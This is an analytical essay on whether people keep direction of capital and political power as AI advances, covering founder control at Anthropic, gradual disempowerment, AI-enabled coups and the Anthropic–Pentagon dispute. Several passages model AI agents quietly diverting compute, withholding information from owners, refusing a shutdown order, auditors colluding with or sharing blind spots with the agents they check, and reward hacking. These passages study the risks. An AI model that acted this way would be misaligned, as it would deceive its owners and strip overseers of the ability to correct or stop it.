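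The trust's directors might struggle with this too. The chief compute officer, Tom Brown, is one of the seven founders. If the founders quietly moved chips away from safety research, the directors would probably learn about it from figures the executives had prepared. To prevent this, a board would have to ask for regular reports on how much compute each team received and have someone independent check them.

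### Protected from whom?

Anthropic argues that it can do what is best for humanity only if it is protected from short-term commercial pressure. A company that answers to impatient shareholders could find it hard to delay a profitable model for six months when safety tests look worrying. At the listing, Dario Amodei said "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*. The prospectus also warned investors that the founders' and the trust's interests might differ from theirs.

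The founders' small stakes make such sacrifices cheap for them. Each owns about 1.8 per cent of the outstanding shares, so a safety delay that costs the company $1 billion costs each of them about $18 million. If they give away 80 per cent of their equity, the personal cost drops to about $3.6 million, though the charities they care about would share the loss. But the same arithmetic applies to perks like Jensen and Meckling's jet. A $1 billion vanity project would cost each founder no more than the delay, and the Class F share would protect both decisions equally well.

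Founder control serves whatever the founder wants, so it can also protect a company from shareholders who want it to behave better. At Meta, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and founder control kept them from forcing a change. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If those shareholders had had more influence, both the children and Meta's other investors might have been better off.

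Independent guardians are an attempt to get the benefits of insulation without relying entirely on the founders, but their record is short and discouraging. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, count only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Three cases can't establish a rule, but in both failures the guardians could make a decision while somebody else controlled the assets or the people needed to carry it out.

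The case for founder control may also weaken over time. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special insight tends to fade while she keeps her votes, and suggested that dual-class shares should expire after a fixed period unless other shareholders renew them. Anthropic's special share has no fixed end date. Mowshowitz expects it to last until well after the company expects AI to transform the world, so the founders would probably still be in charge when their decisions mattered most.

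I find the argument for protecting a mission persuasive only if someone with different interests can remove the people meant to carry it out.

Anthropic's trust comes closer to this than anything at Meta or SpaceX, provided it fills its seats, gets its own information about compute, and cannot be disabled by the managers it oversees. It has not yet had to oppose the founders in public on anything important, so its strength is unknown.

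Shareholders who dislike this can normally sell, but index funds have to hold whatever their index contains. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that by the end of the year these funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares offered. If the savers' pension money is in such a fund and the founders move the chips from medicine to something else, the fund can't outvote them or sell in protest.

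## Can people keep direction when machines manage the capital?

Suppose the savers buy the whole company, including its $10 billion data centre and everything in it, so the founders can no longer outvote them. But the company still needs managers, and AI agents have replaced the executives. The agents work much faster than the executives did and understand the business far better than any saver does.

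The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks history gives reason to doubt the common expectation that humanity can live as landlords do, on income from the machines it owns. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he points out that before the Industrial Revolution, small landowning aristocracies held almost all the capital in most societies and also controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investments, so the aristocrats should have benefited most from industrialization. Yet within a century or two they had become a minor force, in many countries without any violence.

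### The earl and the mill

Millidge starts from the fact that new technology creates new kinds of capital. Suppose an English earl in 1780 has 10,000 acres of farmland, and a neighbour borrows enough to open a small spinning mill. The earl's land yields about what it always has, while the mill earns much more, and its owner puts the profits into a second mill and then a third. In an automated economy, the new capital might be AI systems, compute or something nobody has invented yet.

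The earl could try to protect himself by buying a share of everything, as savers now do with index funds. Millidge thinks this would only partly work. Index funds buy companies that are already large, but in a technological revolution most of the growth happens in new ones. These often need so little outside money that someone like the earl gets no chance to invest.

The earl could also raise the rent. Feudal landlords could take nearly all of a tenant's surplus because they knew roughly what each field would yield. But the earl doesn't know what a field by the river is worth to someone who wants to build a mill there, so he asks too little and the mill owner saves the difference. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up wealth in the same way, because they would know more than the people who supply their capital.

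Millidge adds that even a small leak of capital to newcomers compounds. Suppose the economy doubles, 1 per cent of the new capital goes to newcomers, and existing owners share the rest in proportion to what they have. The original owners' share falls from 100 to 99.5 per cent, and each further doubling cuts it by the same factor. At that rate their share takes 138 doublings to halve, so his argument depends far more on his guess that incumbents today capture less than half of new value than on small leaks. If incumbents captured exactly half, their share would halve in 2.4 doublings. That would take about 48 years in an economy that doubled every 20 years, and less than three in one that doubled every year.

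Finally, suppose the earl does buy shares in an ironworks. He knows nothing about iron, so he can't tell whether its manager is doing a good job. Shareholders already have this problem with human executives. Millidge expects it to become much worse with AI managers that think faster than their owners, coordinate easily with one another, and run businesses that no human understands. People could then lose practical control long before they lose ownership.

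One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Another replied that perhaps 1 per cent of Europeans belonged to the landowning class in the eighteenth century, and that hardly any of their descendants live off land today. Both can be right, since a few families can stay rich after their class loses power.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the mill owner was a person who could own property, whereas an AI agent might itself be owned, along with everything it earned. New industries and badly priced rents would then only move wealth from some people to others. Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AIs receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do receive wages, anyone with chips can make more AI workers, so competition might push their pay down to what it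 costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects economic power to become extremely concentrated, but to remain with people.

I think this objection succeeds against most of the argument, but not the part about the ironworks. An AI manager can decide what the furnaces make without owning anything.

### A battery factory with nobody in it

In *Ascended Economy?*, the writer Scott Alexander imagined how people could lose control of such decisions without anyone intending it. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a bigger yacht and the shareholders want to retire. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

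The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the company now serves trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. The economy still grows, perhaps faster than ever, but hardly anything in it happens because a person wanted it.

Alexander saw an obvious problem with his own story. The first companies must have sold something to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on. Somebody also had to put up the money, so he thinks people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". Firms that traded only with one another would serve no human demand, so they should arise only by accident. Small accidents of this kind do happen, as when two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about the genetics of flies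 cost more than $20 million.

Alexander was more worried about long chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human, and each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer before, the mine could end up doing something very strange. For example, if 99 per cent of the effort at each layer serves the previous layer's goals, only about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100) serves the people at the end of the chain. Alexander didn't know how much of an economy could drift like this. He also didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably appear before anyone could build an economy around it.

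*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people lose the leverage that comes from being needed in culture and government as well as at work, and that their explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, also get weaker. According to the paper, this can happen without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the economy shrinks, but they may live very well. Millidge makes a similar point about the aristocrats' descendants, who have less power than a medieval lord but much better medical care. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need.

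Such scenarios usually assume that AI keeps improving while people keep losing influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. A long pause in AI progress might give the savers time to understand their machines and take back some of the decisions.

### Do clever managers cheat more?

Robin Hanson doubts that handing work to smarter agents leads to disaster. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to a scenario by Christiano in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In that scenario, companies chase profit by manipulating customers, and investors who want to do good get advisers who only make them feel they have done good.

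Hanson treats this as an ordinary agency problem. An agent whose work is hard to observe can often get more than the minimum it would accept, and economists call the extra an agency rent. He finds it plausible that the owner's losses to these rents grow in proportion to what the agent does. If better agents doubled the value of a business, the owner would lose twice as much to them and still come out ahead. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent can be, and still typically find modest losses.

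Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king who needs ministers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the king does worse with clever ministers than with stupid ones, and suspects the king does better with clever ones. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that ministers have sometimes deposed child rulers, a danger that economists rarely count as an agency problem. A commenter pointed out that adult rulers get deposed too, so the useful comparison is whether it happens to children more often.

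*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a review by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, shows that Hanson and Christiano were partly talking about different things. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't need unusually large agency rents, and that people would be richer in absolute terms unless they ended up in a conflict with AI. He worries that AI systems could keep their rents and use them to gain influence, so that people would for the first time have competitors for control of the future.

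On that point the economic models have little to say, because they measure how much an agent takes and not what it later does with the money. Carlier and Davidson also found other reasons not to rely on them:

- **The principal is rarely the weaker party.** They searched widely and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.
- **The principal usually knows every action the agent could take.** The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model without this assumption. A principal might reward an agent for removing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture carbon, when a chemical reaction she hasn't thought of would do the job and kill everyone. Economists have mostly ignored such models because the result is so obvious.
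- **Courts enforce the contracts.** This could fail if the agents became more powerful than the courts, though Carlier and Davidson note that people would also stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement.
- **Small changes in the assumptions can change the result.** A finding about one kind of task may not apply to another.

Part of this literature is reassuring. Competition limits the rents agents can extract, and AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers. An owner could auction the job and pick the agent that gives her the least trouble.

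Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent disloyal, and anyone who predicts enormous losses needs a specific reason. But even if losses stay proportional to activity, as he expects, the owner's share of influence isn't safe, because even a small constant proportion accumulates over time.

### Half gone in 34 years

Suppose the agents at the savers' data centre quietly use some of its chips for purposes of their own. They buy new chips with the profits, but each year another 2 per cent of the chips that still serve the savers ends up serving the agents. Both parts of the stock grow at the same rate. After t years the savers' part is

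0.98^t of the total

The savers' share falls to one half after about 34 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.98). If the stock grows by 5 per cent a year, their half is then 2.6 times as large as everything they started with. They may never suspect anything, because they have become richer every year and still own all the chips on paper. By Christiano's measure, though, half of the resources now serve somebody else's values.

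Not all diversion is this fast. Agents who take a fraction of each year's income, and leave the existing stock alone, need much longer.

| What the agents divert each year | Savers left with half if capital grows 5% a year | If it grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the stock | After 34 years | After 34 years |
| 20% of the income | After 72 years | After 12 years |
| 2% of the income | After about 730 years | After about 120 years |

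Hanson's proportional losses seem closest to the last two rows. An agent who took 2 per cent of the income would hardly matter to anybody alive now at today's growth rates, but would matter to the savers' grandchildren at 40 per cent growth.

The calculation assumes that the agents keep and reinvest what they take. One reason they might not, according to Carlier and Davidson, is that people switch some AI systems off after each job, so those systems can't save anything for later. An agent that has run the same site for ten years, with its own memory and passwords, can accumulate resources much more easily.

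### What nobody thought to forbid

The savers could try to write better instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for an AI with contracts for a person. Programmers often train an AI with a reward function, a rule that gives a score for each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The program instead learned to score more points by circling a few targets and never finishing the race.

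Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in a machine's reward function are normal and mostly unavoidable, rather than a sign of carelessness. Lawyers leave gaps in contracts because they can't imagine every situation, because thinking through each one would take too much effort, or because no court could verify what happened. Programmers face similar limits when they write rewards. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to learn more and revise the reward later.

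Between people, law and custom fill many of the gaps in their agreements. If I promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and a hurricane destroys the crop, we both understand that the promise didn't cover hurricanes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on this kind of shared understanding. Until then, an AI may treat anything its instructions don't mention as permitted.

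The savers' residual control rights cover these gaps, but the savers would almost never get to use them. Such rights work for the owner of a yacht, who usually notices when something unexpected comes up. But an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour fills most of the gaps before its owner knows they exist.

Revising the instructions can also create a conflict. Suppose the savers' agents learn that the savers plan to shift the chips from medicine to battery research. An agent rewarded for medical results will receive less reward after the shift, so it has a reason to withhold information that favors the shift. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its reward differs from what people want, so that each side benefits from influencing the other, which can happen even if the system has no superhuman abilities.

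### Handing over tasks, handing over decisions

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that already navigate the internet, carry out a wide range of online tasks with little human involvement, and increasingly work as assistants and virtual co-workers. AI agents have also acted outside the scope their operators authorised.

In early experiments in 2023, S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that agents based on either model would override the customer's objectives. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training. These models are very old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. But it shows that an agent can fail a customer by putting someone else's objectives first, in this case those of the developer who trained it.

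Companies also use agents to manage other agents, which creates something like Alexander's layers inside a single firm. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor program that divides a job among specialised agents and combines their answers. Each agent sees things that the supervisor doesn't. This is harmless if they all report truthfully, but if one has goals of its own, the result can differ from what the supervisor intended, and the supervisor may pass it on without noticing.

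The amount of work people delegate to AI is a poor measure of how much direction they have given up. Suppose AI writes 90% of one company's code, but people choose every project, read the results and cancel a third of the projects. At a second company, AI writes no code but decides which projects get money, and nobody has rejected its advice for two years. People at the first company have kept far more direction. A developer that reports how much of its own work AI does is mostly measuring how much labor it has delegated. To measure how much direction it has delegated, it would have to record how often people overrule the AI and whether they understood the decisions they let stand.

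### Three auditors

Since the savers can't judge their agents, they could pay other AI systems to do it. Suppose an auditor catches 70 per cent of what the agents try to divert, and the savers recover everything it catches. The loss drops from 2 per cent of the stock a year to 0.6 per cent. Two more such auditors would cut the loss much further if all three made mistakes independently, because a theft would succeed only if all three missed it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

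| Auditors | Share of diversion that succeeds | Years until the savers have half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34 |
| One | 30% | 115 |
| Three that make independent mistakes | 2.7% | About 1,280 |
| Three that make partly the same mistakes | 11% | 315 |
| Three copies of one model | 30% | 115 |

In the fourth row, each auditor still misses 30 per cent, but one attempt in ten uses a trick that none of them can recognise. Even a hundred such auditors could not bring the share of attempts that succeed below 10 per cent.

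Even that figure is too optimistic, because it assumes the agents' methods are fixed. An agent that discovers the trick will use it every time. All the diversion then succeeds, and the savers are back to losing half in 34 years, even though all three audits find nothing wrong. The savers would therefore be safer with three mediocre auditors that failed in unrelated ways than with three excellent ones that shared a blind spot.

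It may be hard to find AI auditors that are independent of the agents they check. Copying makes AI labour cheap and competitive, but copies make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may share faults too, since many learn from similar data and some developers train their models on a competitor's output. The auditors might also cooperate with the agents they check. Hanson himself says agency problems are worse when agents coordinate easily, when they are unique, and when other agents can't see their actions.

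The savers could improve their chances by paying an auditor only when it proves a fault, and by choosing auditors built by developers that would gain from exposing each other. They would also need a way to settle disagreements between auditors. If the auditors disagree about whether 500 chips are missing, someone can count the chips. But if they disagree about whether a ten-year research plan serves the savers' interests, the savers have to decide which one to believe, even though they hired both because they couldn't judge such plans themselves.

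### Stealing the strategy

All these losses come from agents that don't fully share their owners' aims. Christiano has also considered what happens if engineers solve that problem. Under his strategy-stealing assumption, an owner with an aligned AI can do whatever an equally capable misaligned AI can do to gain resources. If people with aligned AI begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should therefore finish with about 99 per cent.

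This addresses much of what happened to the earl. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had that share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The earl wouldn't need to understand mills, because a loyal expert would build them for him.

Christiano called it an assumption because it can fail. People need food, clean air and a stable climate, while a machine may need only electricity, so a misaligned AI can gain from wars or pandemics, a strategy that an owner with an aligned AI would never want to copy. Some people may also hand their wealth to a misaligned system because they mistakenly think it wise. And an owner may care mostly about the next few years, and then an AI that faithfully serves her will let her long-term share shrink.

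Critics have pointed out that an agent that obeys its owner even when she is mistaken will lose to one that ignores its owner. Christiano answers that a good agent would do what its owner would want after careful reflection. But such an agent might refuse an order to shut down because it had concluded that she would regret the order. Her resources would still serve her values, which meets Christiano's test for control, but she would have lost direction because she couldn't redirect them. He replies that most people also want to stay in charge, and an agent that understood its owner would give weight to that. Still, an owner whose agent has just refused an order can't easily tell whether it refused for her sake or its own.

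### The owner who interferes

Competition could cause owners to lose direction of their capital even if no machine ever disobeyed. Suppose two families own similar data centres and have perfectly loyal agents. One lets its agents do as they think best, and its capital grows by 40 per cent a year. The other insists on understanding every large decision first, so it misses opportunities and its capital grows by only 35 per cent. The second family's wealth relative to the first's then halves about every 19 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make companies drop human oversight.

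Davidson doesn't think this disempowers anyone if the agents are loyal. He could compete by letting his AIs make as much money as possible without checking in, and the money would still be his. Refusing to hand decisions to a system that is wiser and better motivated than we are might even be a serious mistake. On this view, the first family has given up work, which it can take back whenever it wants.

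That seems right as long as the family can tell that its agents are loyal. If it can't, the two kinds of loss reinforce each other. Suppose unsupervised agents divert 2 per cent of the capital stock each year. The first family's own capital then grows by 37.2 per cent a year instead of 40, still faster than the careful family's 35. A family that wants to stay ahead of its neighbours should therefore put up with the theft. If every family reasons like this, they all lose ground to the machines without getting ahead of each other. Checking pays for a single family only if it costs less than 2.8 percentage points of growth, so cheaper ways to check an agent's work would do more for owners here than stronger legal rights to intervene.

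The two problems need different solutions. A better-designed agent prevents theft, but a careful family still falls behind its rivals. If every family agrees to check its agents, caution no longer puts a family at a disadvantage, but the agreement won't help if the agents can fool the people who check them. We can tell the problems apart by asking whether the loss would still happen if the agents were perfectly loyal, and whether it would still happen if the owner had no rivals.

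Davidson thinks an agreement should be feasible, because the leading companies and countries are few and deal with each other repeatedly. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power, or than a catastrophe caused by misalignment. But he sketches a version of that future that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell agents that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down the risks. People who worry about this use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks, and only owners who don't mind what is happening remain influential.

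Millidge would prevent the problem by leaving long-term planning to humans. AI could automate a business process or organise an event, but nobody would build agents that pursue their own goals for years without supervision. He thinks there is little economic reason to build them anyway. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an employee who can work steadily towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't, and that the same will be true of machines. The commenter seems more likely to be right, since the savers would presumably want agents that could plan a ten-year medical programme.

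The careful family could also refuse to compete. If nobody could take its data centre, its compute would still grow every year, and the family could use all of it for purposes it understood. Falling behind would hurt the family only if it had to bid against faster-growing neighbours for something scarce, such as land, or if those neighbours became strong enough to ignore its property rights.

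## Would property rights hold against those who command force?

The careful family keeps its data centre only while its neighbours and its government leave it alone. In October 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and the main owner of the oil company Yukos. Security agents arrested him on his plane, the tax authorities sent Yukos bills it could not pay, and by the end of 2004 a state company owned Yukos's largest oil-producing business. Khodorkovsky's legal title and excellent lawyers did not protect him from a government that could imprison him.

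Property rights depend on somebody enforcing them. The police officers who protect Jennifer's steel factory want to be paid, may have relatives in the town, and can refuse an order. If machines could do both the officers' work and the steelworkers', whoever commanded the machines might have little reason to respect anybody else's property.

### Why landowners shared power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that workers could threaten a revolution and a promise of better treatment was not enough to stop them, so European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them.

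Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which landowners keep 70 and workers get 30. A revolution would destroy 40 of this and leave the workers with the other 60. But they can organise one only in about one year in ten, when a war or a bad harvest brings them onto the streets together. The landowners could promise to pay them 60 every year, but once the crowd has gone home they have no reason to keep the promise. Even if they gave up everything in the dangerous years, the workers would average

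0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37

so a revolution would still be worth more to them. An elected parliament can tax the landowners in quiet years too. If it raises the workers' income to 62, they no longer gain by revolting.

In this model, workers need the vote because their strength is temporary. If they could threaten a revolution every year, they wouldn't need it, because the landowners would pay them every year out of fear. People who expect machines to replace them are in a similar position, and a promise of future payments is worth little when it comes from those who will soon stop needing them.

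The landowners can also rule by force. Suppose this costs them 45 a year with human soldiers, including the damage, but only 5 with machines.

| What the landowners do | They keep, with human soldiers | They keep, with machine soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Let the revolution happen | 0 | 0 |
| Give workers the vote | 38 | 38 |
| Rule by force | 25 | 65 |

The landowners prefer to share power only when the soldiers are human. If machines did both the fighting and the farm work, the landowners could stop paying wages and keep 95. Existing democracies are not necessarily safe, since in this model democracy lasts only while overthrowing it would cost the elite more than the taxes do.

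Some evidence supports the model. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out elsewhere. But Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued the same year that the pressure for elections often came from newly rich people, who feared the ruler would take their property. If they are right, owners of compute might defend democracy for selfish reasons, at least while somebody else commands the soldiers.

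### Whom does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that rulers want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs.

A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million and ignore everyone else. The same money divided among 10 million voters comes to $100 each, so hospitals and honest courts will probably win more support than cash. A large coalition also tends to protect property, because seizing one supporter's factory frightens the others.

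A dictator who replaced soldiers and tax collectors with machines would need only the people who could control the machines, perhaps a dozen engineers. They might be extremely well rewarded until the dictator learned to manage without them.

By contrast, the theory predicts that an elected leader will go on serving people whose labour nobody needs, because election rules require her to win about half the voters, whether or not they have jobs. This prediction assumes that she has to leave office if she loses. Today, a losing leader has to leave partly because too few people would help her stay.

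In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of the people who might refuse orders. The systems might openly obey one leader or have secret loyalties. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems might then not need anyone else's consent to take power.

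Their analysis shows that this could happen, not that it is likely. The group would need machines that could hold streets and buildings, and its rivals would have to lack similar machines. But the machines would only have to replace the few hundred thousand people whose refusal can stop a coup, even if millions of nurses and builders still had jobs.

### Living off the machines

Many countries with a lot of oil or minerals have poor public services and unaccountable governments, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government funded by taxes on workers gains when they are healthy and educated, but one funded by oil can neglect them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. Drago argues that if powerful people get their income from machines, they will see no return on preparing anyone for a job. *The Intelligence Curse* defines the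 problem as powerful people losing their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

Norway has a great deal of oil and treats its citizens well, which suggests that the resource curse is avoidable. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. *It's the rents, stupid!*, a study of the curse's politics, finds that the damage comes mainly from patronage and from people competing for resource income instead of producing anything, and that impartial institutions can limit both. But it treats those institutions as the result of people's interests, so they may not last if the people who benefit from them lose the power to defend them.

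Norway hasn't tested that. It had an elected parliament long before it found oil, and most of its economy still needs workers. Kuwait may be a closer comparison for people who hope to live on machine income. Its government gets most of its revenue from oil, employs most working citizens and gives them free healthcare. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, but the government kept paying salaries.

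Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in Kuwait, and they have even less power than the citizens. Production depends on them as a group, but employers can replace any one of them and the state can deport those who organise. So being necessary gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work together.

A more hopeful reply to Drago and Laine is that rich countries already support many people who don't work. About half of Americans have no paid job, counting children and pensioners. Rich countries typically spend around 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, though few pensioners will ever be productive again.

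But pensioners vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. Poor people abroad also produce little for rich countries and need help more, yet rich countries give only about a third of 1 per cent of their income in foreign aid. Votes and family ties seem to explain who gets support much better than generosity towards people who don't work does. This favours people without jobs as long as elections decide who governs, but it isn't evidence that elections would survive.

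### Enough power to break things

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. But they reject the conclusion that democracy must end when labour loses its value, because power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. A worker nobody needs could threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. Such extortion is illegal, but they regard the law as a political choice.

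One proposal is to give ordinary people enough disruptive power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world, so it would not give everyone a virus. The analogy is with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people could go to the gym instead of returning to the fields.

The more people can cause a disaster, the more likely it is that one of them will. If 100 million people could each release a dangerous virus, and one in ten million did so each year without making a demand, there would be ten attacks a year. A strike is a much better threat because it takes many people to carry out, it mostly harms those the strikers are bargaining with, and the strikers can call it off. Few destructive technologies have these properties.

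Some machines can be disabled without killing anybody. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes its most advanced equipment, could remotely shut down chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. This gives China less reason to invade for the factories. But two large companies control the shutdown. The power to disable machines this way seems to go to whoever builds and understands them, so by default it may protect big owners better than it protects citizens.

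### What the French nobles kept

In August 1789 the French National Assembly abolished the nobles' feudal privileges. The revolutionary government later confiscated and sold the estates of those who had fled. But historians estimate that only about a fifth of noble land changed hands, and in 1825 the restored monarchy voted to compensate the families whose land had been taken.

Russian landowners lost all their land after 1917. The new government also refused to repay the tsar's debts. French savers who had lent him money had no way to collect it, and many were ruined. The French revolution had been milder towards owners, partly because many of its supporters owned property or wanted to. Those who bought confiscated land also had a reason to want secure title.

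A government that takes farmland can usually keep it productive, because the people who know how to work it are still there. Oil production was harder to maintain. When Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain kept most buyers away. Output fell by more than 90 per cent in two years, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister. By the 1970s oil-producing countries had more trained staff and a choice of customers, and several took over their industries successfully.

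In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens after it invests. A company can demand generous terms before it drills, because it could drill somewhere else, but it can't take the wells away afterwards. This is the hold-up problem, with the added difficulty that the host government has an army.

A data centre can't be moved out of a government's reach either, but it would be less worth seizing than an estate in Burgundy. If its chips lose 30 per cent of their value every year, a $10 billion site is worth $1.7 billion after five years (10 × 0.7^5). A government that seized it would need new chips, which their makers might refuse to supply. That need protects owners from most governments, but much less from one that has chip companies within its own borders. It would no longer protect them from a government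 whose machines could build and run a chip industry without outside help.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what a powerful state can do without seizing anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

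On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Under the second, Anthropic's owners would have kept the company but lost some control over what it did.

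Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, his order could have deprived Anthropic of most of its rented compute and nearly half its sales, even though the government sent no soldiers to a data centre.

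Several agencies obeyed a social media post and cut off Claude within hours. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The episode should make us less confident that human officials will refuse unlawful orders, although stopping a software subscription is much less serious than firing on a parliament.

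Anthropic's victory was partial, because the department had also designated the company under a second law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

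The law in the California case requires an "adversary" for a supply chain risk, but the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Washington majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* raises the possibility that the ruling lets the government use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

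Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending, so the department could keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers.

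Neither side got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and still raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, though it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The department lost a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". It had given itself 180 days from 5 March to remove Claude, but was still moving classified work to other models on 11 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

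Other officials behaved as if they still needed the company. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary told Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract. By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

The case also shows how little an AI company can physically do once a state has its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. Anthropic's restrictions are only contract terms. If the department ignored them, Anthropic would have to somehow find out and then ask a court, which is part of the same state, to enforce them.

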